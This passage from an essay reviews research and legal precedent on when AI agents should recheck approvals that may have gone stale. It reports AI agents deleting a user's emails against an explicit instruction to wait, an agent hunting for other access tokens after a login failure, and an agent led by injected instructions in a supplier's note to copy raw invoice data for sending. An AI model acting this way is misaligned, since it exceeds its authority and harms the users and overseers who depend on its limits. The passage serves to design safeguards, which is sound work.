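Even with a good record, an agent may not realise that enough time has passed that it should check the facts again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a dataset called TicToc. In each conversation, an agent looks something up, some time passes, and the user asks a follow-up question. The agent can answer from what it found earlier or use its tools to look again.

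TicToc covers 76 scenarios, from archives that rarely change to stock markets that change within seconds. The researchers produced 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long delay. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people clearly agreed.

A model's score is the average of two percentages: how often it looked again when people thought it should, and how often it answered directly when people thought another look was unnecessary. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

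Without any information about time, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models looked again more often when they had timestamps, whether or not people saw a need to. They also looked again more often in longer conversations, as if they were judging a fact's age by the number of messages since. The Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning included a timestamp in it less than 4% of the time.

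A general reminder to be aware of the time made little or no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most other models hardly at all. Several small models did score much higher after training on part of the dataset and being tested on the rest.

This suggests that the models lacked practice rather than ability, and a later study points the same way. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose the right action based on a task description and the time elapsed. For example, it had to decide whether to refresh stored data that may have expired. When the prompt included the time, the model chose correctly in 98.9% of the standard test cases. These were multiple-choice questions with clear rules, so they were much easier than deciding whether a user still wants to go to Lisbon.

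Siavoshian and colleagues also say that ordinary code is more reliable than a model for simple expiry dates and deadlines. The record's "when to look" column is just as simple. A scheduler can start the daily check, and the payment tool can require a fresh one, so the model only has to interpret what the check finds and doesn't have to keep track of whether four days have passed.

### Acting on outdated memories

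Changes can be hard to notice because people rarely announce that something they said earlier is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions breaking a leg at basketball. The user never says that they have stopped cycling, but an assistant that then plans their commute by bike has failed to consider how the injury affects it.

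STALE contains 400 such cases in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Half of the changes concern the same fact as the earlier statement, as when someone who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland. The rest, like the broken leg, concern a different fact that affects the first.

The researchers tested each case in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held ("Does the user still commute by cycling?"). They made a request that took the old fact for granted, such as asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. They also made a neutral request that the change should affect, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week. The table gives the share of correct responses, averaged over both kinds of change.

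| System | Direct question | Request that assumes the old fact | Neutral request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best among the models without an added memory system. It usually identified outdated facts when asked about them, but it mostly complied with requests that assumed those facts were still true.

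This matters for approvals because users often give instructions that assume the fact that may have changed. A user who writes "Book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference" assumes that there is a conference in Lisbon, and the agent rereads those words each time it returns to the task. The STALE results suggest that the agent will do better if the record also includes a direct question about each fact, such as "Is the conference still in Lisbon?", which the agent must answer before paying. Nobody seems to have tested this on approvals.

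An agent may find new information and still not use it. When a request assumed the old fact, LightMem, a memory system, found the newer message 77.5% of the time, but its answer was still wrong in 99% of the cases where it found the message. LightMem had stored both the old and new statements without determining which was current.

CUPMem, the researchers' own system, makes that decision when new information arrives. It labels each older memory that might be affected as one to keep, out of date, replaced or unknown. It also searches for memories about related subjects, so if the user breaks a leg, it also checks memories about their commute. The "unknown" label stops the assistant from relying on the old fact when there is no new one. When the organisers' email arrives on Wednesday, the agent could label the venue as replaced and the user's plan to attend in person as unknown.

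Adding CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But on neutral requests the combination scored only 37.5%, well below Gemini on its own, so a correct label doesn't guarantee a correct action either. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports similar evidence for removing old entries. After facts had reversed, memory systems that only added new entries did worse than having no memory, while systems that revoked the contradicted entries stayed accurate.

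TicToc tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models in STALE are from early 2026. So both studies are better evidence of which mistakes to guard against than of how often agents in late 2026 make them.

### Permissions that end with the subtask

Some changes are predictable because the agent's own progress causes them. Once the agent has bought the ticket, it no longer needs the user's card, although the card still works. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes that a permission should end with the subtask that justified it, and introduces Portico, a system that enforces this for coding agents.

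Suppose a coding agent must add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change over to a second. At the start, Portico lets it edit only the first file and run the tests for that file. When the agent asks for access to the second file, Portico checks that the task's written contract allows this and issues a temporary permission. When the tests pass, Portico withdraws the permission and rejects any attempt to use it again. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it can't change the file without a new permission.

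The agent can't end or extend a permission by announcing that a subtask is finished. Portico accepts only events from trusted sources, such as tests it ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the workflow, or a decision by an authenticated person. For the Lisbon booking, a contract could allow the agent to search for flights from the start and to use the card once it has checked the facts in the record. The airline's confirmation would end the agent's access to the card, and the contract would prohibit hotel bookings throughout.

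Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a system that issued the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, Portico blocked every attempt and the other system allowed every one. Portico is designed to block such reuse, so the result confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how often agents would reuse old permissions without being prompted to.

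Agents completed fewer runs under Portico's extra control. In a group of coding tasks that often required additional permissions, they completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In a smaller set of runs on real software projects, they completed 31 of 42, compared with all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some permissions ended too early, and the agent then had no trusted way to get them back. If the Lisbon agent lost access to the card because the airline's website crashed halfway through the payment, the user would be annoyed but could restore access with one message.

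An agent that uses Portico still needs the approval record. If the conference moves online while the agent is still choosing a seat, the permission to use the card stays in force because the subtask hasn't ended.

### When the agent loses the instruction

All of this works only if the agent still has the record on Friday. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an AI agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in the main one it started deleting emails.

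Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about it and describes her screenshots, in which the agent runs one deletion command after another while she asks what it is doing. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026), in Fortune, writes that the agents deleted the entire inbox.

Yue said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. In compaction, the software around a model replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long for the model to process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. Others suspected that OpenClaw's settings told it to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*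 reports that Yue had deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, but thought she might have missed something. Yue's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published evidence that confirms it or rules it out.

If Yue is right, the agent had lost part of its record of what she said, while her wishes and her inbox had not changed in any way that mattered. Checking the outside world would not have revealed the loss, and rereading the summary wouldn't have either, because a summary doesn't show what it leaves out.

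Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the incident. They asked an agent based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until the user said so. After the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, they had a model summarise it and sent the agent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

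The summary dropped the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Losing the instruction therefore seems to explain most of the deletions. When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, agents still made unapproved deletions in 13 sessions, so they sometimes broke the rule even when they had it.

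In the researchers' wider tests, most of which used small or open models, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the instructions that restricted how the model should work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) looked at stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and about two were missing by the tenth. In summaries of real sessions between programmers and agents, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

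Users may not notice when a summary drops an instruction, because the work goes on as before. Salle and colleagues found that more frequent summaries hardly changed how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks. An agent can reread its code to see how far it has got, but a rule that existed only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. A summary would probably keep "Book a flight to Lisbon" but might drop "Check with me if anything about the conference changes."

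The approval record should therefore be kept in a file outside the conversation, in the user's exact words, and ordinary software should show it to the agent again after every summary. Wang and colleagues tested a similar method, in which a separate step picked out the user's restrictions and added them to each summary. This preserved more than 90% of the restrictions, and in multiple-choice tests the model then followed them 93 to 96% of the time.

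A failure rate of 4 to 7% is still too high for a tool that deletes emails or spends money, so the tool needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's memory. Yue's agent could have had permission to read emails and suggest deletions, but no working delete command until she approved a list. In the Lisbon case, the payment tool could stay disabled until software has loaded Monday's record and found a fresh answer to each question in it. If the record is missing, the agent should ask the user what they approved instead of reconstructing the approval from a summary.

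## Pausing, asking again and carrying on

Once the agent has noticed a change, it has options besides buying the ticket or giving up on it. The table shows five possible responses.

| Response | What has changed | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on and report | The opening talk is in a different hall | Buys the ticket and mentions the new hall in its confirmation |
| Do only the part still covered | The user asked for tickets for themselves and a colleague, and the colleague has resigned | Buys the user's ticket and asks about the other one |
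| Hold a reversible option | Airport staff may strike, and the airline will hold the fare for 24 hours at no charge | Takes the hold and asks |
| Pause and ask | The conference will last one day, not three | Asks before it buys anything |
| Stop | The conference has moved online, and the user has no other reason to go | Doesn't buy, and tells the user why |

In the last row, the agent should conclude that the user would no longer agree, so its authority has ended under § 3.09. It may ask for a new instruction, but it can't rely on the old one if nobody answers. In the other rows, the agent still has authority for at least part of the task and must decide whether to use it straight away.

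Doing part of a task sometimes leaves the user worse off than doing none of it. A flight out is little use without a flight back, and a shop creates a new problem if it tells only half its customers about a price rise. Before splitting a task, the agent should check that the part it plans to finish is useful without the rest.

Holds need similar care. Some expire if nobody pays, but others charge the card after a day or two, and an agent that forgets about one of these will buy the ticket by accident. If the airline charges for the hold, the user's approval must cover that fee too.

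### What the agent has to pass on

In all five cases the agent tells the user something. Under § 8.11 of the Restatement of Agency, an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows or should know if it has reason to think the principal would want them, or if they are material to its duties. The principal can say they don't want to hear certain facts. The agent may also withhold a fact if sharing it would breach a superior duty to someone else, as could happen when an agent works for several people in one company. § 8.11 is broader than the *Montgomery* test, which is mainly about risks and alternatives, because it covers any kind of news, including a cheaper flight.

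An approval that is still valid doesn't remove this duty. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Holmes v. Cathcart* (1903), Helen Holmes of Buffalo owned twelve houses in St. Paul that needed repairs, and her agent, Alexander Cathcart, was trying to exchange them for other property. A man named Horeish offered a brick building with a $15,000 mortgage and about $1,600 in unpaid taxes and interest. He first wanted all twelve houses but later agreed to take two houses and $200. Instead of telling Holmes this, Cathcart said she could have the building for all twelve houses and $1,000. He arranged for an apartment company to pay the rest of the debt in return for the other ten houses. Holmes agreed to the exchange.

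The trial judge ruled against her, reasoning that she had lost nothing because she had been willing to give up all twelve houses. The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered a new trial. It held that following specific instructions doesn't necessarily fulfill an agent's whole duty. If an agent learns after receiving its instructions that better terms are available, it must tell the principal.

The court relied on an earlier Minnesota case, *Hegenmyer v. Marks*, in which an owner had told her agent to sell a lot at a certain price. The agent then learned that the lot had buildings on it, and he knew the owner had been unaware of them when she set the price. The majority held that he defrauded her by selling at that price without telling her, although the judge who wrote the opinion said he disagreed.

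Both agents needed to disclose what they knew before they completed the deal. An AI agent likewise has to tell the user beforehand about any fact that could change the user's decision, but news of the new lecture hall can wait for the confirmation. Section 2020 of the California Civil Code separately requires agents to use ordinary diligence to keep their principals informed of their actions, so an agent that carries on should still report the purchase.

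An agent's silence can also hurt the user in disputes with other people. The law often treats an agent's knowledge as its principal's, and DeMott (2003) describes this as central to how agency law assigns responsibility. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, a user could lose a refund by missing a deadline in an email that only the agent had read.

### When to wait for an answer

Telling the user about a change takes one message. Waiting for a reply takes longer, so the agent needs a way to decide when waiting is worthwhile.

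Suppose the agent still has authority to buy a ticket that costs $100 to cancel. Let *p* be the chance that the user would now object, *L* the loss if the user objects after the agent has bought the ticket, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent buys without asking, it causes no loss when the user still wants the ticket and a loss of *L* when they don't, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the cost is *c* either way, but a correct answer prevents the loss. The agent should therefore ask when

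*p* × *L* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

Here *L* is $100. If the user values their time at $60 an hour and takes two minutes to read the message and reply, *c* is $2. Asking is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 2/100, or 2%. At 1%, the expected loss is $1, so the agent should buy without asking.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) credits the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with early expected-utility models for single decisions of this kind.

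The agent can usually estimate *L* from the terms of the ticket, but *p* is harder. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) approximates the chance that the user will correct the agent as one minus the probability the agent assigns to its best guess about what they want. An agent that is 70% sure the user wants a direct flight would expect a correction 30% of the time. This works only if the agent's confidence is realistic, since an overconfident agent will hardly ever see a reason to ask.

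When the agent has no news, it can use the decay model to estimate how *p* grows with time. At the illustrative rate of 0.05 relevant changes a day, *p* after *t* days is 1 − e^(−0.05*t*). This reaches 2% when

*t* = −ln(0.98)/0.05 ≈ 0.40 days, or about 10 hours.

An agent that can't look anything up should therefore check with the user before it relies on an instruction more than about 10 hours old. If the user sent the instruction at 10 a.m. on Monday, the agent should check before relying on it from about 7.40 that evening. It should ask when it is about to act rather than every 10 hours, because the answer matters only then, and a reply from Monday evening would be too old by Tuesday morning.

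Looking something up is much cheaper than asking. If checking the organisers' page costs one cent, it is worth doing once *p* exceeds 0.01%, which *p* does after about three minutes. The agent should therefore look first and ask about whatever it can't find. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can either search for missing information or ask a busy person. In its worked example, the agent asks at once if a question costs 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, after three if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60.

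*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that asking a question has no information value if no answer would change what the agent believes, what it may do or what it does next. "Did you see that the talk has moved to Hall B?" is one such question if the agent will buy the ticket whatever the user says.

### Irreversible actions and slow answers

The harder an action is to undo, the larger *L* is and the sooner the agent should ask. The cost of asking is $2 and the rate is 0.05 a day throughout the table.

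| Loss if the user objects | Ask once *p* exceeds | Age at which the instruction needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| $5, a small cancellation fee | 40% | 10 days |
| $100, a large cancellation fee | 2% | 10 hours |
| $5,000, the only copy of some business records | 0.04% | 12 minutes |

The last row requires more precision than any agent has, because nobody can reliably tell a 0.04% chance from a 0.4% chance. People also can't assign a value to some losses, such as the only photographs of a dead parent. For actions like these, a fixed rule that the agent always asks before deleting the only copy of something is safer than a calculation.

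Delay pushes the other way. Let *D* be the cost of waiting if the user still wants the ticket, for example because the fare rises in the meantime. If they no longer want it, waiting costs nothing. Asking now costs *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D* on average, so the agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *D*, which is the same as *p* > (*c* + *D*)/(*L* + *D*).

If waiting is likely to add $10 to the fare, the threshold for the ticket with a $100 cancellation fee rises from 2% to about 11%, and the first check with the user moves from 10 hours to about 2.3 days.

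On Friday, four days after the instruction, the agent has checked every source it can and found no changes. Changes it can't detect occur at a rate of 0.01 a day, so *p* is about 3.9% and the expected loss is $3.92. That is more than the $2 cost of a message, but the agent should still buy if the fare is likely to rise by more than $2 while it waits. For a non-refundable $420 ticket, the expected loss would be about $16, so it would be worth asking a user who normally replies within minutes.

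A hold can remove most of the cost of waiting. Suppose the organisers have cut the conference to one day, there is a 50% chance that the user would object, and waiting would add $40 to the fare. Buying without asking has an expected loss of $50. Asking costs $22 on average, $2 for the message plus half of the $40. If the airline will hold the fare for $10, holding it and asking the user costs $12 in total.

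The formula applies only while the agent has authority. If the last cheap seat is about to go and the next one costs $300 more, the threshold for asking is about 76%. Under the formula, an agent that was 70% sure the user would object could still buy the seat, when it should conclude that it no longer has permission. A high cost of waiting can be a reason not to ask about a purchase that the approval still covers, but it can't restore an approval that has lapsed. Emergencies in which the agent can't reach anyone raise further problems.

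In a long task, the agent also has to choose when to ask. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise AI agents, and seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something had gone wrong, they usually went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they save the most time. In a five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each later step 85 to 90% of the time. The model places checks after the second and third steps, but not after the fourth.

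They then tested the model on 48 people who supervised simulated agents. The extra checks reduced the average time to finish a task by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them to a single check at the end. The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. An agent that deletes an inbox can't redo that step, so it needs a check first, even if the check slows the task.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research showing that people need time to recover from a badly timed interruption. An agent with several small questions and no deadline can wait for a natural break and send them together.

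### Why asking more can protect less

The basic rule depends on the user reading the question and answering it correctly. Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic says frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure doesn't prove this by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. But it does help explain how the habit forms, since people who say yes to about 13 of every 14 requests will seldom change their answer by reading the next one.

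*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives an example in which a person choosing between two options makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each round of questions slightly reduces the value of the result. The best policy in this example is to ask for confirmation once, because the person then gives two wrong answers in a row only 1% of the time. That figure assumes that the mistakes are independent. Asking twice may not help if someone clicked yes out of habit the first time, because they will probably do it again.

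In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways of handling permissions on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

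One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let eight of the actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. People in the third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

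| | Approve every action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of overreach prompts that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than review by a model (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

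The rules blocked least because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 cases of overreach. Their "never" rules stopped 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 through. They got prompts for the other 199 and approved 133. A "never" rule on private information would have stopped two kinds of overreach without blocking any necessary action, but only 10 of the 35 chose it.

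It isn't clear why this group approved so many prompts. Part of the reason may be that the most cautious people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. That can't fully explain it, because 19 of the 35 people in the whole group let the agent read their private messages, compared with 12 of the 34 who approved every action individually. Perhaps people who had already set rules felt that they had done their checking, but we can't tell from Yan's data.

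Fatigue from too many prompts doesn't explain the result either, because the people who saw the most prompts blocked the most overreach, and sessions lasted only about 11 minutes. The study is better evidence of a different problem, which is that an agent gets another chance to get approval when it asks about something the user could have ruled out.

The result is less alarming because the money and private messages were imaginary, and because Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreach, even if the person wanted it. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so, and they may have thought it was a good idea. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random.

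An agent should treat a clear refusal as settled. If the user has set a limit of $500, the agent can tell them once that the fare is now $610, but it shouldn't ask again every time the fare changes. For actions the user can easily reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel, followed by a chance to undo the action. The agent might write, "I'm buying the refundable ticket at 6 p.m. unless you tell me not to." This is reasonable if the earlier approval still covers the purchase, but if that approval has ended, the agent can't treat the user's silence as a new one.

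Systems can also limit how often they interrupt. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget for optional questions and assigns a larger penalty to questions whose answers are unlikely to be useful. Claude Code's auto mode avoids many prompts by having the agent look for a safer method when the classifier blocks an action. It stops the agent and asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

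### What a renewed request should contain

A person can read a request carefully and still approve the wrong thing if the request leaves out important facts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the original restriction.

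The researchers designed an approval screen to prevent this. It quotes the user's original words, identifies the exact action and recipient, states the combined effect of this step and earlier ones in a single statement, and links that statement to the evidence. For the shortened conference, an agent could send a message along the same lines:

> On Monday you asked me to "book me a flight to Lisbon for the conference." Yesterday the organisers cut the conference from three days to one (their email is attached). The ticket is still $420, and cancelling it later would cost $100. I can buy it as planned, look for a cheaper flight or leave it. I won't buy anything until you reply.

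A user who sees only "Continue with booking? Yes/No" has to remember what they asked for and won't learn that anything has changed. Offering other options matters because a user who still wants to go might now prefer to fly home the same evening, and a yes-or-no question wouldn't reveal that.

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, with 20 people seeing each kind. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions.

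| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

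Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the true effect could be zero. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, whichever screen they saw. Unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use, and people who rarely see one may be less alert.

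A fuller request is worth the extra reading only when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is large enough. People caught 45% of the unsafe requests with the short description and about 76% with the organised version, which took them twice as long. If the short request costs $2 of the user's time and the full one costs $4, the extra $2 prevents a further 31% of the expected loss, so the full request is worthwhile only when *p* × *L* is more than about $6.50.

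Users may trust a summary even when it is wrong. In the researchers' design, software records what the agent has done, and the agent's own account is not used. An agent trying to finish its task might otherwise describe a change as minor. Users should also be able to open the organisers' email to check the summary.

The user's reply covers only what the agent's request described. If the user agrees to the $420 ticket and the airline then replaces it with one that stops in Madrid, the agent needs to ask about the new ticket. If the ticket stays the same, the agent can record the reply and date the approval from then.

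### Who decides that the task has changed

An agent can ask a good question only if something makes it stop first. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, argues that the agent shouldn't decide alone when to stop. An agent can pursue a legitimate goal through workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Soto proposes that the system around the agent should reauthorise it whenever the task changes materially.

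One of Anthropic's examples shows the problem. An agent couldn't log in to a service partway through a task, so it started searching the computer for other access tokens, which are like digital keys. It was still trying to do what the user wanted. If asked whether the search was part of the task, it might well have said yes, because it needed a token to finish.

Outside checks are also useful when the agent has lost track of what it was doing, because it then can't reliably judge whether it has moved on to a new task. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report about one of the company's own agents from October 2026. After a reset, the agent took up an unrelated malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to a message, though it never ran them.

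Handing work to a second agent causes a similar problem. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task at handover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that permission for one way of reaching a goal may not cover another. For example, permission to read a document needn't include permission to send it to an outside service.

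The main argument for relying on the agent's judgment is that outside software may not detect the changes that matter. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, wouldn't see the organisers' email. Only an agent or person who reads it and understands why the user wanted the ticket can tell that the purchase no longer makes sense. More checks can also mean more prompts. Kolt (2026) also warns that monitoring might not work well on AI agents, because they act at great speed and scale and people can't interpret their decisions.

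Hossain and colleagues' second experiment gives more support for outside checks. They let two small open models work on tasks that contained attacks, with and without software that blocked an action if it broke the user's restrictions or the evidence was incomplete. Without anyone having to answer a prompt, the software reduced the number of runs with unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. With the software, each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But when the software could monitor only part of what the agent did, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

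The better arrangement uses both outside software and the agent's own judgment, and lets the agent add stops but not remove them. The software can require a new check before the agent uses a new tool, pays a new company, contacts a new person, deletes something permanently or hands over its work, and after any reset. That check needn't involve the user if the approval record already settles the matter. The agent watches for changes in the world that the software can't interpret, and asks when it finds one. If the Lisbon agent decides that a second travel site is as good as the airline's, it can recommend the site, but the payment tool should stay locked until the record or the user confirms the new payee.

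## Whether a change can widen a permission or lift a refusal

The changes so far have either ended the agent's permission or left it unchanged, but a change can also seem to give the agent more freedom. Suppose the user set a $500 fare limit on Monday because that was the most their department would pay. On Thursday the department raises its limit to $800, and on Friday the fare is $610. Or suppose the user said "nothing through Madrid" because the baggage handlers there were on strike, and the strike has since ended. In cases like these, may the agent ignore the restriction because the reason for it is gone?

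A change in circumstances can arguably widen a permission or lift a refusal, because if an approval lapses when the reason for it disappears, a restriction should too. Courts have accepted similar reasoning for surgeons, ships' masters and railway companies, but usually only when nobody could ask the person concerned.

Some changes only appear to widen a permission. If the user said "nothing through Madrid until the strike is over", the restriction ends with the strike because the user decided on Monday that it would. The agent only has to check that the strike is over. The decision is harder if the user gave a reason, or the agent guessed one, and nobody said what should happen if that reason no longer applied. The user may also have had a second reason, such as hating to change planes.

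### Surgeons who did more than the patient had agreed to

In *Kennedy v. Parrott* (1956), the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled for a surgeon who had punctured a patient's ovarian cysts while removing her appendix. The court explained that the older, stricter rule came from a time when surgeons operated in people's homes without anaesthetic. Patients were usually awake and could answer a question, and if they passed out, their family was in the house. By 1956, patients were unconscious in an operating theatre and their relatives might be several floors away. The court quoted a Latin maxim that when the reason for a law changes, the law changes too.

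The court limited the new rule accordingly, to times when the patient can't consent and nobody authorized to consent for her is immediately available. The cysts were just under an inch across, but such cysts can grow to hold six to eight quarts of fluid. The surgeon could otherwise have left her on the table while he looked for a relative, or closed the incision and told her about the danger afterwards.

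Two Canadian cases show that convenience alone doesn't justify going beyond what a patient agreed to. In *Marshall v. Curry* (1933), a surgeon repairing a hernia found that the patient's left testicle was badly diseased and removed it. According to *No waiver necessary for a medical emergency*, the court dismissed the patient's claim because the surgeon had found something neither of them expected and had acted to protect the man's health and possibly his life. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found fibroids in the patient's womb that could have made another pregnancy dangerous, so he tied her tubes. She sued and won $3,000. According to Case Judgments' *Murray v McMurchy*, the fibroids posed no immediate danger, so she could have decided for herself later. Her husband had signed a general consent form, but it didn't cover sterilisation.

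The surgeon in *Murray* never gave his patient the choice, though he may have saved her a second operation and many patients would have thanked him. The surgeon in the Kentucky Court of Appeals' *Tabor v. Scobee* (1952) had a similar excuse for removing a patient's fallopian tubes without asking her or her stepmother, who was apparently in the hospital. He said that the tubes would have had to come out "within six months anyway", but that would have left plenty of time to ask.

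By the North Carolina court's own maxim, the stricter rule should return for an AI agent whose user can answer a message.

### Agents who could not reach their principals

Commercial law addresses a problem like the surgeon's through a doctrine called agency of necessity. It grew out of cases about ships' masters who ran out of money in foreign ports and couldn't get instructions from home. A casebook from Thomson Reuters (2021) lists four conditions. The person must have been in charge of someone else's property, there must be a commercial need to act, contacting the owner must be impossible or extremely difficult, and the person must act in good faith for the owner's benefit.

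The standard example is *Great Northern Railway v Swaffield* (1874). A railway company delivered a horse to a station and found nobody there to collect it. The company put the horse in a stable, paid the bill and later recovered the money from the owner, who had never agreed to the stabling.

LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law* (2018) describes *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), in which another railway company had to pay damages for selling tomatoes without trying to contact their owner. The company had agreed to carry them from the Channel Islands to London. Bad weather delayed the ship for three days, and a strike by the company's workers at Weymouth delayed unloading for another two. Some of the tomatoes had gone bad, so the company sold the load locally. It may well have been right that they would not reach London in a saleable condition, but it could have contacted the owner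 when the ship arrived.

In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock Ltd* (1924), a Romanian buyer had bought furs from a London firm and largely paid for them when the German occupation of Romania cut off communication, so the firm could not ask for instructions. The firm kept the furs for a while and then sold them, assuming that the occupation would last. But the furs were not perishable, they were rising in value, and the buyer had been willing to wait. The court found that the sale was neither necessary nor made in good faith.

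These two cases are easy to confuse. The railway company had a plausible need to sell but didn't ask first, while the fur dealers couldn't ask but had no need to act. An AI agent that has sent three unanswered messages has tried to ask, but it hasn't yet shown that it needs to act.

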